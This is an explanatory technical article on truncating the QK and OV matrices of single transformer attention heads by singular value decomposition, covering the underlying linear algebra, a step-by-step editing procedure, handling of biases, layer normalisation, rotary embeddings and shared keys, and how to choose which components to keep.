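# Editing a Transformer's Attention Heads by Low-Rank Truncation

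## What an attention head's weights do and what truncation removes

Low-rank truncation edits a trained language model by simplifying one of its attention heads. Transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all current language models, use attention heads to move information from earlier words in a text to later ones. A head's behaviour depends on a fixed set of weights, and two matrices summarise what those weights do. A standard method from linear algebra splits each matrix into pieces ranked by strength. The edit keeps a few of the strongest pieces, deletes the rest and leaves every other weight in the model unchanged. Researchers use such edits mostly to learn which part of a head does a given job, and occasionally to make a model better at a task.

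"Strongest" refers to the size of the weights, not to their effect on the model's predictions, and this causes most of the confusion about truncation.

### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or symbols from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 entries. The model turns each token into a vector of d numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then converts the last token's final vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has d = 768 and twelve layers of twelve attention heads each.

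Most later work uses the description of this machinery in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which calls the running vector at each position the residual stream. Every head reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, then adds its result back. The feed-forward layers (MLPs), which process each position separately, do the same. Nothing overwrites the stream, so at any depth it is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier parts of the model have added.

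A single head can be edited on its own because the heads in a layer run in parallel and their outputs add up. Changing one head's weights therefore doesn't affect what the other heads in that layer compute. But heads in later layers take the altered residual stream as input, and side effects arise there.

### The QK matrix and the OV matrix

A head has four weight matrices. The query, key and value matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V each map a d-dimensional stream vector to h dimensions, and the output matrix W_O maps h dimensions back to d. The head dimension h is 64 in GPT-2 small.

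Let the vector x_i be the stream at the current position i, and x_j the stream at a position j no later than i. The head computes a query W_Q x_i and a key W_K x_j, and their dot product is the attention score of j. The softmax function turns the scores for all positions up to i into positive weights that sum to one. The head then averages the value vectors W_V x_j using those weights, multiplies the average by W_O and adds the result to the stream at position i.

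Queries and keys only ever meet in a dot product, and the output matrix only ever acts on averaged values. The four matrices therefore collapse into two:

$$\text{score}(i,j) = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$$

$$\text{output}(i) = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

Here A_ij is the attention weight from position i to position j. The QK matrix decides where the head attends, and the OV matrix decides what the head writes once it has attended. (Implementations also divide the scores by the square root of h, a constant that makes no difference to the decomposition.)

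Elhage and colleagues justify treating the two matrices separately with a thought experiment in which they run the model once to record every attention pattern, then run it again with those patterns held fixed. On the second run, each head's output is a linear function of its input. Changing a head's OV matrix therefore leaves that head's own attention pattern intact on a given input, while changing its QK matrix affects where the head attends but not what it would copy from each position. Their algebra drops bias terms and folds layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each read, into the weights, except for a factor that varies with position. Anyone editing a real model has to put both back.

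The products are also better to edit than the four original matrices because their entries have a fixed meaning. Rotating the h internal coordinates of the queries and keys together changes W_Q and W_K but leaves their product and the attention scores the same, so the entries of W_Q alone have no fixed meaning.

In GPT-2 small, each product is a 768 by 768 matrix with 589,824 entries. Everything a head handles passes through h internal dimensions, 64 in this case, so both matrices have rank h, meaning their outputs have only h independent directions (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024, *Talking Heads*). An OV matrix of rank 64 ignores input along at least 704 of the stream's 768 dimensions. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) likewise concludes that a head can read from and write to only a small subspace of the stream. It also finds a faint tendency for heads to read from distinct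 subspaces and write to slightly less distinct ones.

A head is low-rank before anyone touches it, then. Truncation takes the rank from h down to some smaller k.

### Components, and what the Eckart–Young theorem guarantees

The tool for the job is the singular value decomposition, or SVD. It writes any matrix M of rank h as a sum of h rank-one pieces:

$$M = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \dots + \sigma_h u_h v_h^\top$$

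Each term is called a component. The numbers σ_1 to σ_h, the singular values, are all positive and run from largest to smallest. In an OV matrix, a component takes the dot product of the incoming vector with its input direction v_i, multiplies it by the singular value σ_i, and writes the result along its output direction u_i. The input directions are orthogonal to one another, as are the output directions. In a QK matrix, both directions apply to inputs. The direction u_i picks out a feature of the current position, and v_i picks out a feature of the position it might attend to. The component multiplies the two dot products together, scales the result by σ_i, and adds it to the attention score.

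Truncation to rank k keeps the first k terms and drops the others. At k = h nothing changes, and at k = 0 the edit to an OV matrix amounts to ablating the head to zero. The usual measure of how much survives is the retained energy, the share of the summed squared singular values that belongs to the kept components:

$$\text{retained energy} = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_h^2}$$

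Setting all but the k largest singular values of a matrix to zero gives the nearest matrix of rank k. *The Approximation of One Matrix by Another of Lower Rank* (Eckart and Young, 1936) proved this for distance measured as the square root of the summed squared differences between entries. The squared error is the sum of the squared singular values removed. The nearest matrix is unique unless the smallest singular value kept equals the largest one removed.

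For a given k, no other matrix of that rank is closer to the head's original weights than the truncated one. This guarantee is narrow, because Eckart and Young's criterion gives every entry of the matrix equal weight and does not depend on the vectors the matrix will multiply or on what happens to the result afterwards.

### A two-component example

If a head's OV matrix has just two components, with singular values 3 and 1, its squared singular values sum to 9 + 1 = 10. Truncating the matrix to rank one removes the smaller component, which contributes 1 to that sum, so the retained energy is 90%.

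Now suppose the head attends to a position whose stream vector has coordinate 0.2 along the first input direction and 2.0 along the second. The full matrix writes 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 along the first output direction and 1 × 2.0 = 2.0 along the second. The truncated matrix writes only the 0.6. The energy of the output falls from 0.36 + 4 = 4.36 to 0.36, so truncation removes about 92% of the output's energy at that position, even though it changes the weights only slightly.

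Swap the two coordinates and the picture reverses. The full output becomes (6.0, 0.2), the truncated output (6.0, 0), and 99.9% of the energy survives. The general rule follows from the right angles between the output directions:

$$\|Mx\|^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2\,(v_i^\top x)^2$$

Each component contributes its squared singular value times the squared projection of the input onto its direction. Retained energy accounts for only the first factor. It predicts the average loss correctly if real inputs spread evenly over all the input directions, but there is little reason to expect that of a trained model. *SVD-Attention* (2026) starts from the same doubt on the QK side, namely whether real inputs use a head's full rank budget or leave some directions unused.

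Some evidence suggests that a weight matrix's smallest singular values matter. *Small Singular Values Matter* compared the singular values of weight matrices in pretrained transformers with those of purely random matrices. The largest values differed from the random ones, as expected, but so did the smallest. Where values differed, their singular vectors overlapped considerably with the main directions of variation in the model's activations. The study examined whole weight matrices, not the QK or OV products of single heads, so it gives reason for caution about truncating a head but does not measure the effect.

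Merullo and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary", the name that isn't repeated. Certain heads in the middle layers send a signal that keeps a later head from attending to "John". In one of these heads, the signal travels along the third-strongest of the 64 components. That component's weights line up with the later head far better than those of any other, five standard deviations above the average. In another head, the signal travels along the second-strongest component. Truncating these two heads to rank one would delete both signals, while truncating them to rank three would keep both. The researchers also zeroed the best-aligned component in one head at a time and measured the later head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the repeated one. This difference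 fell by 7 to 14% for three of the four heads tested, and the fourth showed no strong effect.

Even the output energy in the example is only a proxy for behaviour. Losing the 2.0 has no effect if no later layer uses the second output direction, but if a later layer depends on that direction alone, the surviving 0.6 does not make up for the loss.

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so a component of the QK matrix that raises every position's score by the same amount has no effect on the attention pattern, however large its singular value. A component with a small singular value can still change where the head attends if it separates two positions whose scores are otherwise close.

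### Previous-token, induction and duplicate-token heads

Some heads are named for what they consistently do. A previous-token head, for example, attends to the position just before the current one. In *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) score heads for this behavior by averaging the attention weight that each position gives to the previous one on random tokens. A perfect previous-token head would score 1.

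An induction head continues a pattern that has already appeared. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it by two properties on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, and its output raises that token's logit. Because the tokens are random, knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help predict the next one.

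A duplicate-token head attends from a token to its earlier occurrence, one position before where an induction head would attend. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) identified two in GPT-2 small while tracing how the model handles the sentences about John and Mary. They concluded that these heads mark the second "John" as a repeat by writing the position of the first. They found the same attention pattern on random tokens, but did not examine the QK and OV matrices to confirm the mechanism.

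An induction head cannot work alone. Suppose the text contains A B, then other material, then A again, and the model should predict B.

1. At the first B, a previous-token head in an early layer attends back one position to A. Its OV matrix writes A's identity into the stream at B, which now holds two facts: this token is B, and A came before it.
2. At the second A, an induction head in a later layer forms a query from the current token, A. Its QK matrix compares this query with the keys of earlier positions. The key at B carries the note "A came before", so B gets a high score.
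3. The induction head attends to B, and its OV matrix copies B's identity into the stream at the current position. That raises the logit of B.

In K-composition, one head's output becomes part of another head's key. The term that matters in the attention score is $e_A^\top W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, e_A$, where $e_A$ is A's token vector. The signal passes through two low-rank matrices in a row, and truncating either can break the match. Truncating the induction head's OV matrix can spoil the copy even when the match succeeds.

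Song and colleagues observed this arrangement form while training tiny transformers, without feed-forward layers, on sequences that contained a repeated segment. A two-layer model learned to copy segments that were longer than any in its training data and drawn from a different distribution of tokens, while a one-layer model never did. When each layer had a single head, the two-layer model's errors dropped abruptly just as the ten strongest output directions of the first head's OV matrix aligned with the ten strongest key-side directions of the second head's QK matrix. Their alignment score uses only the best-matched pair of directions from the two sets, so it shows that the heads had come to share a channel but doesn't show how wide the channel has to be.

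One component is too few for the QK matrix. With a single component, the score of a position is the singular value times one number from the current token times one number from that position. The highest score therefore goes to the position with the largest number if the current token's number is positive, and to the position with the smallest if it is negative. Since at most two positions in any text can score highest, a rank-one QK matrix cannot match thousands of different tokens each to its own earlier occurrence. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) justifies using the SVD on the grounds that a head often tests for a pair of low-dimensional features, but notes that heads which detect identical tokens do not fit that description.

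This is consistent with measurements on GPT-2 small, where Merullo and colleagues found channels of one or two dimensions for two kinds of communication between heads, but not for the link from a previous-token head to an induction head.

In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) used the weights of all a model's heads to find a two-dimensional subspace of the residual stream. Deleting that subspace removed 82 to 96% of the induction ability of six models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The deletion affects every head at once, and it shows that induction needs these two dimensions, but not that they are sufficient. Truncation tests sufficiency because it removes everything except the chosen directions, so its results can differ from Wang's without contradicting them.

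Real circuits are also more complicated than the three steps above. After publication, Elhage and colleagues corrected a software error in one of their diagrams. The corrected version shows two induction heads using the output of both the previous-token head and a head that attends to the last several tokens. Wang and colleagues found that induction heads in GPT-2 small help signal that a name has been repeated, which is a different use from predicting the next token. An edit that preserves a head's score on repeated random tokens could still damage a function like this.

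### Where the idea came from

Elhage and colleagues' 2021 framework supplied the QK and OV matrices to decompose. They mostly summarised these matrices by their eigenvalues, which they used to detect copying, and said they hoped a better decomposition would be found. According to Wang's account of the literature, Millidge and Black were interpreting individual weight matrices using their singular vectors by 2022. Sharma, Ash and Misra reported in *The Truth is in There* (2023) that reducing the rank of selected whole weight matrices could improve a model's performance.

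Merullo and colleagues turned to the SVD because the existing measure of communication between two heads gave mostly noise on GPT-2 small. Computing the measure separately for each component gave a clear signal. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* found that the singular vectors of some QK matrices in GPT-2 correlate with features of words that matter for the task with the two names. It also proposed that a head can serve more features than it has dimensions by using a different subset of components for each. If so, one component may belong to several subsets, and deleting it would slightly weaken several functions. *Beyond Components* likewise treats a head as a set of separate computations along its singular directions, whereas earlier work had treated it as one indivisible unit.

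Researchers have zeroed components one at a time, or reduced the rank of matrices that serve an entire layer. They have less often kept only the top k components of one head and left the rest of the model unchanged.

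## How to truncate one head, step by step

Putting the truncated matrix back into the model takes more care than deleting components, because models don't store QK or OV matrices. They store the four thin matrices W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, and running attention with the multiplied-out products would be "horribly inefficient", as Elhage and colleagues put it. The truncated matrix therefore has to be split into two factors of the original shapes.

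The steps below apply to GPT-2 small, which adds position information to the token vectors at the start and gives every head its own keys and values. Many newer models do neither and need a different version of step 6.

### The algorithm

1. Load the model in 32-bit precision or higher. Fold the layer-normalisation weights into the query, key and value weights, and move the head's value bias into the layer's output bias. (Both operations have their own sections below.)
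2. Cut out the head's slices. In the Hugging Face version of GPT-2 small, one 768 by 2,304 matrix holds the queries, keys and values of all twelve heads in a layer. Head 5, counting from zero, has columns 320 to 383 for its queries, 1,088 to 1,151 for its keys and 1,856 to 1,919 for its values. It also has rows 320 to 383 of a separate output matrix. Transpose each slice to match the formulas here.
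3. Form the product M, which is W_O W_V for an OV edit and W_Qᵀ W_K for a QK edit.
4. Compute the SVD, M = U S Vᵀ, and keep only the first h singular values and their directions. The rest are zero apart from rounding error.
5. Choose k and set every singular value after the k-th to zero. Call the result S_k.
6. Split the truncated matrix into two factors, giving each the square root of the singular values:

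$$\text{OV:}\quad W_O' = U\sqrt{S_k}, \quad W_V' = \sqrt{S_k}\,V^\top \qquad\qquad \text{QK:}\quad W_Q' = \sqrt{S_k}\,U^\top, \quad W_K' = \sqrt{S_k}\,V^\top$$

7. Write both factors into the slots the old ones came from. The shapes still fit, since a zeroed singular value just leaves an empty internal dimension. Keep dividing the scores by the square root of h. Code that shrinks the head to width k and divides by the square root of k instead would double every score at k = 16.
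8. Run the whole procedure with k = h before trying any smaller k. The head's attention pattern, its output and the model's logits should all match the original to within rounding error.

Merullo and colleagues used this split to run GPT-2 small with single components removed.

Step 8 matters because a wrong transpose or a leftover bias can look exactly like an effect of truncation. The model still runs and produces plausible text that is only slightly worse. At k = h nothing should change, so any difference is a bug. The test doesn't detect whether you kept the weakest components instead of the strongest. You can catch this by multiplying the new factors together at some intermediate k, subtracting the result from M, and checking that the sum of squared entries matches the sum of the squared singular values removed.

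Libraries also differ in which side of a matrix the input goes on. Merullo and colleagues used TransformerLens, an open-source Python library for inspecting transformers, which puts the input on the left. Its OV product is the transpose of the one used here, so the output directions are its right singular vectors. The QK matrix is the same under both conventions.

### A worked split

Suppose the stream has three dimensions and the head has two:

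$$W_O = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&9&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix}4&0&0\\0&9&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The singular values of the product are 9 and 4, with square roots 3 and 2. Step 6 with k = 2 gives

$$W_O' = \begin{pmatrix}0&2\\3&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V' = \begin{pmatrix}0&3&0\\2&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The new factors look different from the originals, but their product is still W_OV. The strongest component now occupies the first internal dimension. Truncating to rank one replaces both 2s with zeros and retains 81/97, or about 84%, of the energy. If the head attends fully to a position whose stream vector is (2, 1, 5), the original head writes (8, 9, 0) and the truncated head writes (0, 9, 0), with the vector's third coordinate affecting neither output.

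Splitting the singular values evenly is a convention. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py*, the source file for the library's main model class, includes an experimental option that puts all of S into the value matrix. The output matrix then only rotates its input, so the head's internal vector has the same length as the head's output and is easier to interpret. For queries and keys, the option splits S evenly because there is no obvious reason to favor either one. In exact arithmetic, the model behaves the same under any of these choices.

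### What the SVD costs

A standard SVD of a d by d matrix takes a number of operations proportional to d³. For GPT-2 small, that is about 453 million per head, ignoring constant factors, which any laptop can handle. The number of operations grows quickly with model size. *Spectral taxonomy of QK circuits in transformer models* gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, where d is 16,384, and adds that the SVD of such a large matrix is sensitive to rounding error. A single head's product in that model has 268 million entries.

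Nobody needs to build that matrix. Elhage and colleagues recommend keeping low-rank products in factored form, and TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/FactoredMatrix.py* (2025) shows how to get the SVD from the factors:

1. Take the SVD of each thin factor, W_O = U_A S_A V_Aᵀ and W_V = U_B S_B V_Bᵀ.
2. Multiply the inner parts into a small h by h matrix, C = S_A V_Aᵀ U_B S_B.
3. Take the SVD of C, which gives U_C S V_Cᵀ.
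4. The product's output directions are the columns of U_A U_C, its input directions are the columns of V_B V_C, and its singular values are those in S.

The result is exact. Four of the calculations take about d × h² operations each, which is 3.1 million in GPT-2 small, and the work on C adds little. The total is roughly 13 million operations, a thirty-fifth of what the direct route takes. For Llama 3.1 405B, whose heads are 128 wide, the total is about 1.1 billion operations instead of 4.4 trillion.

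### Truncating OV, QK or both

Truncating a head's OV matrix doesn't change its attention weights, so the effect on the head itself is easy to predict. The head now applies the truncated matrix to the same weighted average of stream vectors, and its output lies in a k-dimensional subspace.

A QK truncation changes the weights in that average, and softmax makes the result harder to predict. Suppose a head scores two positions at 4 and 1, which gives them weights of 95% and 5%. If truncation halves both scores, the ranking stays the same but the weights become 82% and 18%, so the head copies much more from the wrong position. An induction head can fail this way even when the right position still has the highest score.

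The two edits also have different effects at k = 0. An OV edit removes the head's output, except for any constant from its value bias. A QK edit gives every position the same score, so the head writes an unweighted average over the text so far, which may do more damage than ablating it. Some heads are inactive on much of the text. *Spectral taxonomy of QK circuits in transformer models* describes how the QK side can suppress a head's writing by sending its attention to punctuation or to the marker that opens the text. Deleting the components responsible would make such a head write where it used to do nothing.

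Truncating both matrices at once changes which tokens the head attends to and limits the information it moves from them, so a drop in performance could come from either change. It is better to test each edit alone first, and k need not be the same for both. An induction head might need many components to match tokens and fewer to copy them, or the reverse.

### Truncating the product or its factors

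In the worked example, truncating W_O and W_V separately destroys the head, though it would be simpler than truncating their product. Rank-one truncation keeps only the larger entry of each matrix, which is the 4 in W_O and the 9 in W_V. The 4 reads from the first internal dimension but the 9 writes to the second, so the product of the truncated matrices is zero.

A component's strength in the product depends on both factors and on how well they line up inside the head. Truncating the factors separately ignores this alignment, and the result depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. For example, multiplying the first row of W_V by 8 and dividing the first column of W_O by 8 leaves the head's computation unchanged. W_V then has strengths 8 and 9, and W_O has 0.5 and 1, so truncating them separately keeps the second internal dimension in both. This gives the best rank-one approximation, whereas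 truncating the original factors separately lost everything.

The even split in step 6 removes this problem. Each factor's singular values are then the square roots of the product's, in the same order, and truncating the factors separately gives the same result as truncating the product.

Truncating a whole layer is even less like truncating one head. A layer's value matrix stacks the value weights of all its heads, so cutting its rank, as Sharma, Ash and Misra did with whole weight matrices, keeps the strongest components of the entire stack. A head with small weights can lose nearly all of them that way, while a head with large weights in the same layer loses almost none. We can therefore learn little from such edits about how many components any single head needs.

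### Projection edits

A projection edit stops the head from using anything outside a chosen subspace of the residual stream. If the columns of V form an orthonormal basis for the subspace, then VVᵀ keeps the part of a vector inside the subspace and deletes the rest. Replacing W_QK with W_QK VVᵀ restricts the keys, because the projection then acts on x_j, the vector at the position the head might attend to. A projection on the left, UUᵀ W_QK, acts on x_i and restricts the queries.

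The OV matrix has two sides as well, and each of the four projections requires a change to only one stored matrix:

| What the edit restricts | Edited product | Change to the stored weights |
|---|---|---|
| Queries: what the current position can look for | UUᵀ W_QK | W_Q becomes W_Q UUᵀ |
| Keys: what earlier positions can match on | W_QK VVᵀ | W_K becomes W_K VVᵀ |
| Reading: what the head can pick up once it attends | W_OV VVᵀ | W_V becomes W_V VVᵀ |
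| Writing: what the head can add to the stream | UUᵀ W_OV | W_O becomes UUᵀ W_O |

Truncation is the special case of projection in which the subspace comes from the top k singular directions of the head's own matrix. Projecting on either side then gives exactly the truncated matrix. Keeping all h directions leaves the matrix unchanged. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) relies on this fact to break attention scores into contributions from single directions.

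The Eckart–Young guarantee no longer applies if the subspace isn't the one spanned by the head's top singular vectors. In the worked example, projecting the reading side onto the single direction halfway between the first two axes also gives a rank-one matrix, but it retains only 50% of the energy, compared with 84% for truncation. This loss may be acceptable, because a subspace chosen for its role in some behaviour can preserve that behaviour better than the head's strongest directions do.

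Song and colleagues made edits of this kind on the key side. They stacked the QK matrices of several induction heads, took the strongest right singular directions of the stack, and projected the QK matrices of a quarter of the model's heads onto that shared subspace. They also made the opposite edit, using I − VVᵀ to remove the subspace and keep everything else. The subspace had 50 dimensions in GPT-2, a little below the rank of a single head, and 200 in Llama 2 7B, where each head has rank 128. A projection that wide may not lower a head's rank at all, though it still blocks whatever the head used to read outside the subspace, so their subspace dimension r is not comparable to the rank k kept in a truncation.

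### Bias terms

GPT-2 adds a learned constant, or bias, to every query, key and value. The value bias is the easiest to remove. A head's attention weights sum to one, so averaging the value bias with those weights returns the bias itself, and the head always adds the constant W_O b_V to the layer's output, wherever it attends. Moving that constant into the layer's output bias and setting b_V to zero therefore leaves the model's outputs unchanged. TransformerLens does this by default for every head in a layer.

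The order matters because step 6 gives the head new internal coordinates. A value bias still in the old coordinates would pass through the new W_O and produce a different constant. This error shows up at k = h.

For the QK matrix, expanding the dot product gives four terms:

$$(W_Q x_i + b_Q)^\top (W_K x_j + b_K) = x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j + b_Q^\top W_K x_j + x_i^\top W_Q^\top b_K + b_Q^\top b_K$$

The last two terms are the same for every position j, so they cancel in the softmax. The key bias therefore has no effect on attention in a model like GPT-2, and an editor can set it to zero. The query bias matters because the term b_Qᵀ W_K x_j raises the scores of some positions regardless of the current token. There are at least three ways to deal with it.

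TransformerLens adds a coordinate fixed at 1 to the stream and appends the biases to the weights as an additional column, as Elhage and colleagues also suggest. The SVD then runs on a matrix with d + 1 rows and columns, and the library separates the weights and biases afterwards. Including the biases changes the components. A large bias can dominate the leading component and cause truncation to remove another component that would otherwise have been kept.

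Franco and colleagues shift the stream vectors and leave the QK matrix unchanged. They use the pseudoinverse of W_Q to find a vector c with W_Q c = b_Q, then add c to x_i before applying the QK matrix. In a weight edit, the new query bias becomes W_Q′ c. The components are still those of the plain QK matrix, and truncation applies to the bias term too. The method requires W_Q to have full rank, with no direction so weak that inverting it amplifies rounding error. Franco and colleagues checked this in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. The ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value was below 1,000 in all three, well within the range that works in 32-bit arithmetic.

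The bias term can also be kept in full, because any k below h leaves an unused internal dimension. That dimension reproduces the term exactly if its query always equals 1 (zero weights and a bias of 1) and its key row equals b_Qᵀ W_K. This is the cleanest choice for testing only the matching between tokens, though the head's QK side then has rank k + 1.

### Layer-normalisation scales

Layer normalisation subtracts a stream vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Every step except the division can be folded into the weights that follow. For the queries, W_Q becomes W_Q times a diagonal matrix of the gains, and b_Q becomes b_Q plus the original W_Q times the normalisation bias. Keys and values work the same way.

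Folding doesn't change what the model computes, but it changes the SVD. If a coordinate has a gain of 0.1, a weight of 5 on it acts like a weight of 0.5, but an SVD of the unfolded matrix uses the full 5. Subtracting the mean removes one direction, the one in which all coordinates are equal, from every vector the head reads. Unless the editor also removes that direction from the weights, part of a component's singular value can come from an input that never occurs. Two people who truncate the same head to the same k can therefore get different models if only one of them folded first.

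The running model still divides by the standard deviation, which rescales the whole vector at a position by a single number. For the edited head, that number depends only on what earlier layers wrote, so the truncated matrix receives the same rescaled vector as the full one did. But if truncation makes the stream at some position longer or shorter, every later read from that position changes scale, including reads along directions the edited head never wrote to.

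Folding can't be used with some architectures. TransformerLens turns it off for OLMo 2, which normalises after a layer instead of before it, and for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only some of the feed-forward weights. It also advises against this kind of processing in reduced precision.

### Rotary position embeddings

Llama, Gemma, Pythia and many other models don't add position information to the token vectors. They rotate each query and key by angles that grow with its position, turning the internal coordinates in fixed pairs. When a query meets a key, only the difference between the two rotations remains:

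$$\text{score}(i,j) = x_i^\top\, W_Q^\top R_{\,j-i}\, W_K\, x_j$$

The rotation R sits between the query and key weights and depends on the distance between the two positions, so the head has a separate QK matrix, with its own SVD, for every distance. Merullo and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, and Anthropic gives a similar warning about attributing attention scores to features in its Transformer Circuits Thread. The OV matrix has no rotation, so OV truncation works as before.

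Step 6 fails on the QK side because it replaces the head's internal coordinates with new ones sorted by singular value, but the model still rotates them in the old pairs. The attention scores are therefore wrong except when a position attends to itself, even at k = h.

Projection avoids this, because it acts on the stream before the query and key weights do. For every distance,

$$W_Q^\top R_{\,j-i}\,(W_K VV^\top) = (W_Q^\top R_{\,j-i}\, W_K)\,VV^\top$$

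Replacing W_K with W_K VVᵀ restricts the keys exactly, at every distance, and does not change the internal coordinates on which the rotation acts. Replacing W_Q with W_Q UUᵀ does the same for the queries. Without rotation, projecting one side onto the head's top k directions truncates the matrix, and projecting the other side as well adds nothing. With rotation, the one-sided and two-sided edits differ at every distance except zero, so anyone reporting such an edit has to state which one they used.

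The remaining question is which SVD to take the directions from. Song and colleagues used the QK matrix for distance zero, where R drops out. They also measured how well two heads' subspaces match at distances of 5, 10, 15 and 20, and found no significant differences. This is only mildly reassuring, because they used a toy model with one head per layer, each as wide as the 64-dimensional stream, and measured alignment between weights rather than the behaviour of an edited model. A more careful choice would be to stack the QK matrices for all the distances that matter to the task and take the strongest right singular directions of the stack, which minimise the total squared error of a key-side projection over those distances.

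Franco and colleagues instead absorb the rotation into the stream vectors, much as they do with biases. Each head then has one fixed QK matrix and needs only one SVD. This works well for tracing why a head attended where it did, which is their purpose, but it is less convenient for editing. Truncating their fixed matrix filters the queries and keys after rotation, which can't be done by changing the ordinary weights. The edit would require another multiplication in the running model, and the edited scores would generally depend on the two tokens' positions in the text as well as the distance between them.

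### Shared keys and values

In many models, groups of query heads share one set of key and value weights to save memory, though each head still has its own W_Q and W_O. Step 6 always overwrites W_K or W_V, so truncating one head changes every head in its group. Even at k = h, the other heads' W_Q or W_O would no longer match the coordinates of the shared keys or values.

The other heads in the group may well have related functions. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B both have four heads per group. The six induction heads that Song and colleagues selected in Mistral 7B fall into two groups, and four of the ten they selected in Llama 3 8B make up one complete group. Their selection method favours this pattern because it scores heads partly on the shared key weights. Even so, editing the shared keys to weaken one induction head in these models is likely to weaken several.

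One remedy is to give each head its own copy of the shared weights, and TransformerLens has a setting that ungroups them. This uses more memory and slightly changes the model's architecture.

It is usually simpler to put the whole edit into the weights that the head doesn't share. Let U_k hold the k strongest left singular directions of the head's own product. Then

$$W_O' = U_k U_k^\top W_O \qquad \text{or} \qquad W_Q' = W_Q\, U_k U_k^\top$$

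truncates the OV or the QK matrix to rank k without touching the keys or values. Both are projections from the table above, and both reproduce the original head at k = h. The OV version is an exact truncation in any of these models. The QK version is exact where there are no rotary embeddings. Where there are, it restricts the queries at every distance but matches the truncated matrix only at distance zero. Restricting the keys of a single head still requires ungrouping.

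## Choosing which directions to keep, and how many

The procedure above doesn't specify the rank k. In trained models, a head's singular values don't divide clearly into a few large ones and many tiny ones, so there is no obvious cutoff. The components with the largest singular values are also often not the ones a given behaviour depends on.

### Singular values rarely show where to cut

GPT-2 medium is larger than GPT-2 small, but its heads are also 64 dimensions wide. The singular values of its OV matrices tend to drop steeply over the first few components and then shrink at a slow, nearly constant rate until the 64th, with no gap between the components in use and the rest.

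The singular values that *Beyond Components* lists for GPT-2 small fit this pattern. In head 11.8 (layer 11, head 8, both counting from zero), they fall from 6.52 for the seventh-strongest OV component to 4.32 for the 24th, or about 2.4% per component. A head whose 64 singular values all fell at this rate would need 14 components to retain half its energy and 41 to retain 90%. Real heads need somewhat fewer because their singular values fall more steeply at first. A target such as 90% always gives a value of k, but the singular values don't change noticeably at that point.

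In many late heads of GPT-2 medium, the strongest component only promotes the most common or the rarest tokens, while weaker and more interesting components promote recognisable topics. One head in layer 22 has a component for words related to fire and another for words related to ice. When a prompt calls for the word "fire", deleting the fire component lowers that word's log-probability much more than deleting the head's other components does, and deleting the ice component raises it. Removing one component from one head can therefore have a specific effect, but it seldom changes the model's overall behaviour, because many heads and feed-forward layers contribute to the output.

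### Nearly equal singular values

Suppose two components have exactly the same singular value σ. Together they contribute

$$\sigma\,(u_1 v_1^\top + u_2 v_2^\top)$$

Rotating u_1 and u_2 by some angle within their plane, and v_1 and v_2 by the same angle within theirs, leaves this sum unchanged. The matrix determines the two planes but not the individual directions within them, so SVD software returns one of infinitely many equally valid choices.

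Singular values that are close but not equal cause a milder form of the problem. In head 9.7 of GPT-2 small, the strongest OV component (9.23) promotes "their" and "they", and the next (8.87) promotes "his" and "he". Now suppose a small change to the weights adds an amount e to the link from each component's input direction to the other's output direction. Both pairs of directions then turn by an angle θ, where

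$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2e}{\sigma_1 - \sigma_2}$$

With e = 0.18, about 2% of either singular value, the singular directions turn by 22.5 degrees. If the gap between the singular values were 5 instead of 0.36, they would turn by only 2 degrees. Folding in layer normalisation can easily alter a matrix by more than 2%, so two careful editors could get quite different second components from the same head.

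Such near-ties are common because the singular values decay slowly. At 2.4% per component, a singular value of 5 is only 0.12 above the next one. A cut between these two components keeps one direction in the plane they span and discards the other, but the weights barely determine which two directions these are. It is safer to move k to the nearest visible gap and to keep or delete a run of nearly equal components together. A label such as "the fire direction" is reliable only if the direction stays nearly the same after a small random change to the weights.

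### Four ways to rank components

The singular value is only one way to rank a head's components. For component i of an OV matrix, the main options are:

| Ranking | Score of component i | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| By singular value | σ_i | The head's own weights |
| By what a later head reads | ‖u_iᵀ W_QK‖ / ‖W_QK‖, with W_QK from the later head | The weights of both heads |
| By output on real text | σ_i² times the average of (v_iᵀ x)² | Sample text, and a record of what the head reads |
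| By learned mask | A number between 0 and 1, found by training | Prompts for one task |

Here x is the attention-weighted average of the stream vectors the head reads. The score in the second row is for a later head that reads the signal through its queries.

Keeping the top k components in any ranking except the first is a projection edit rather than truncation in the strict sense. If the columns of U_S are the output directions to keep, replacing W_O with U_S U_Sᵀ W_O keeps exactly those components.

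### Ranking by what a later head reads

Elhage and colleagues proposed a composition score to measure how strongly one head's output can feed into another head:

$$CS(A, B) = \frac{\|AB\|_F}{\|A\|_F\,\|B\|_F}$$

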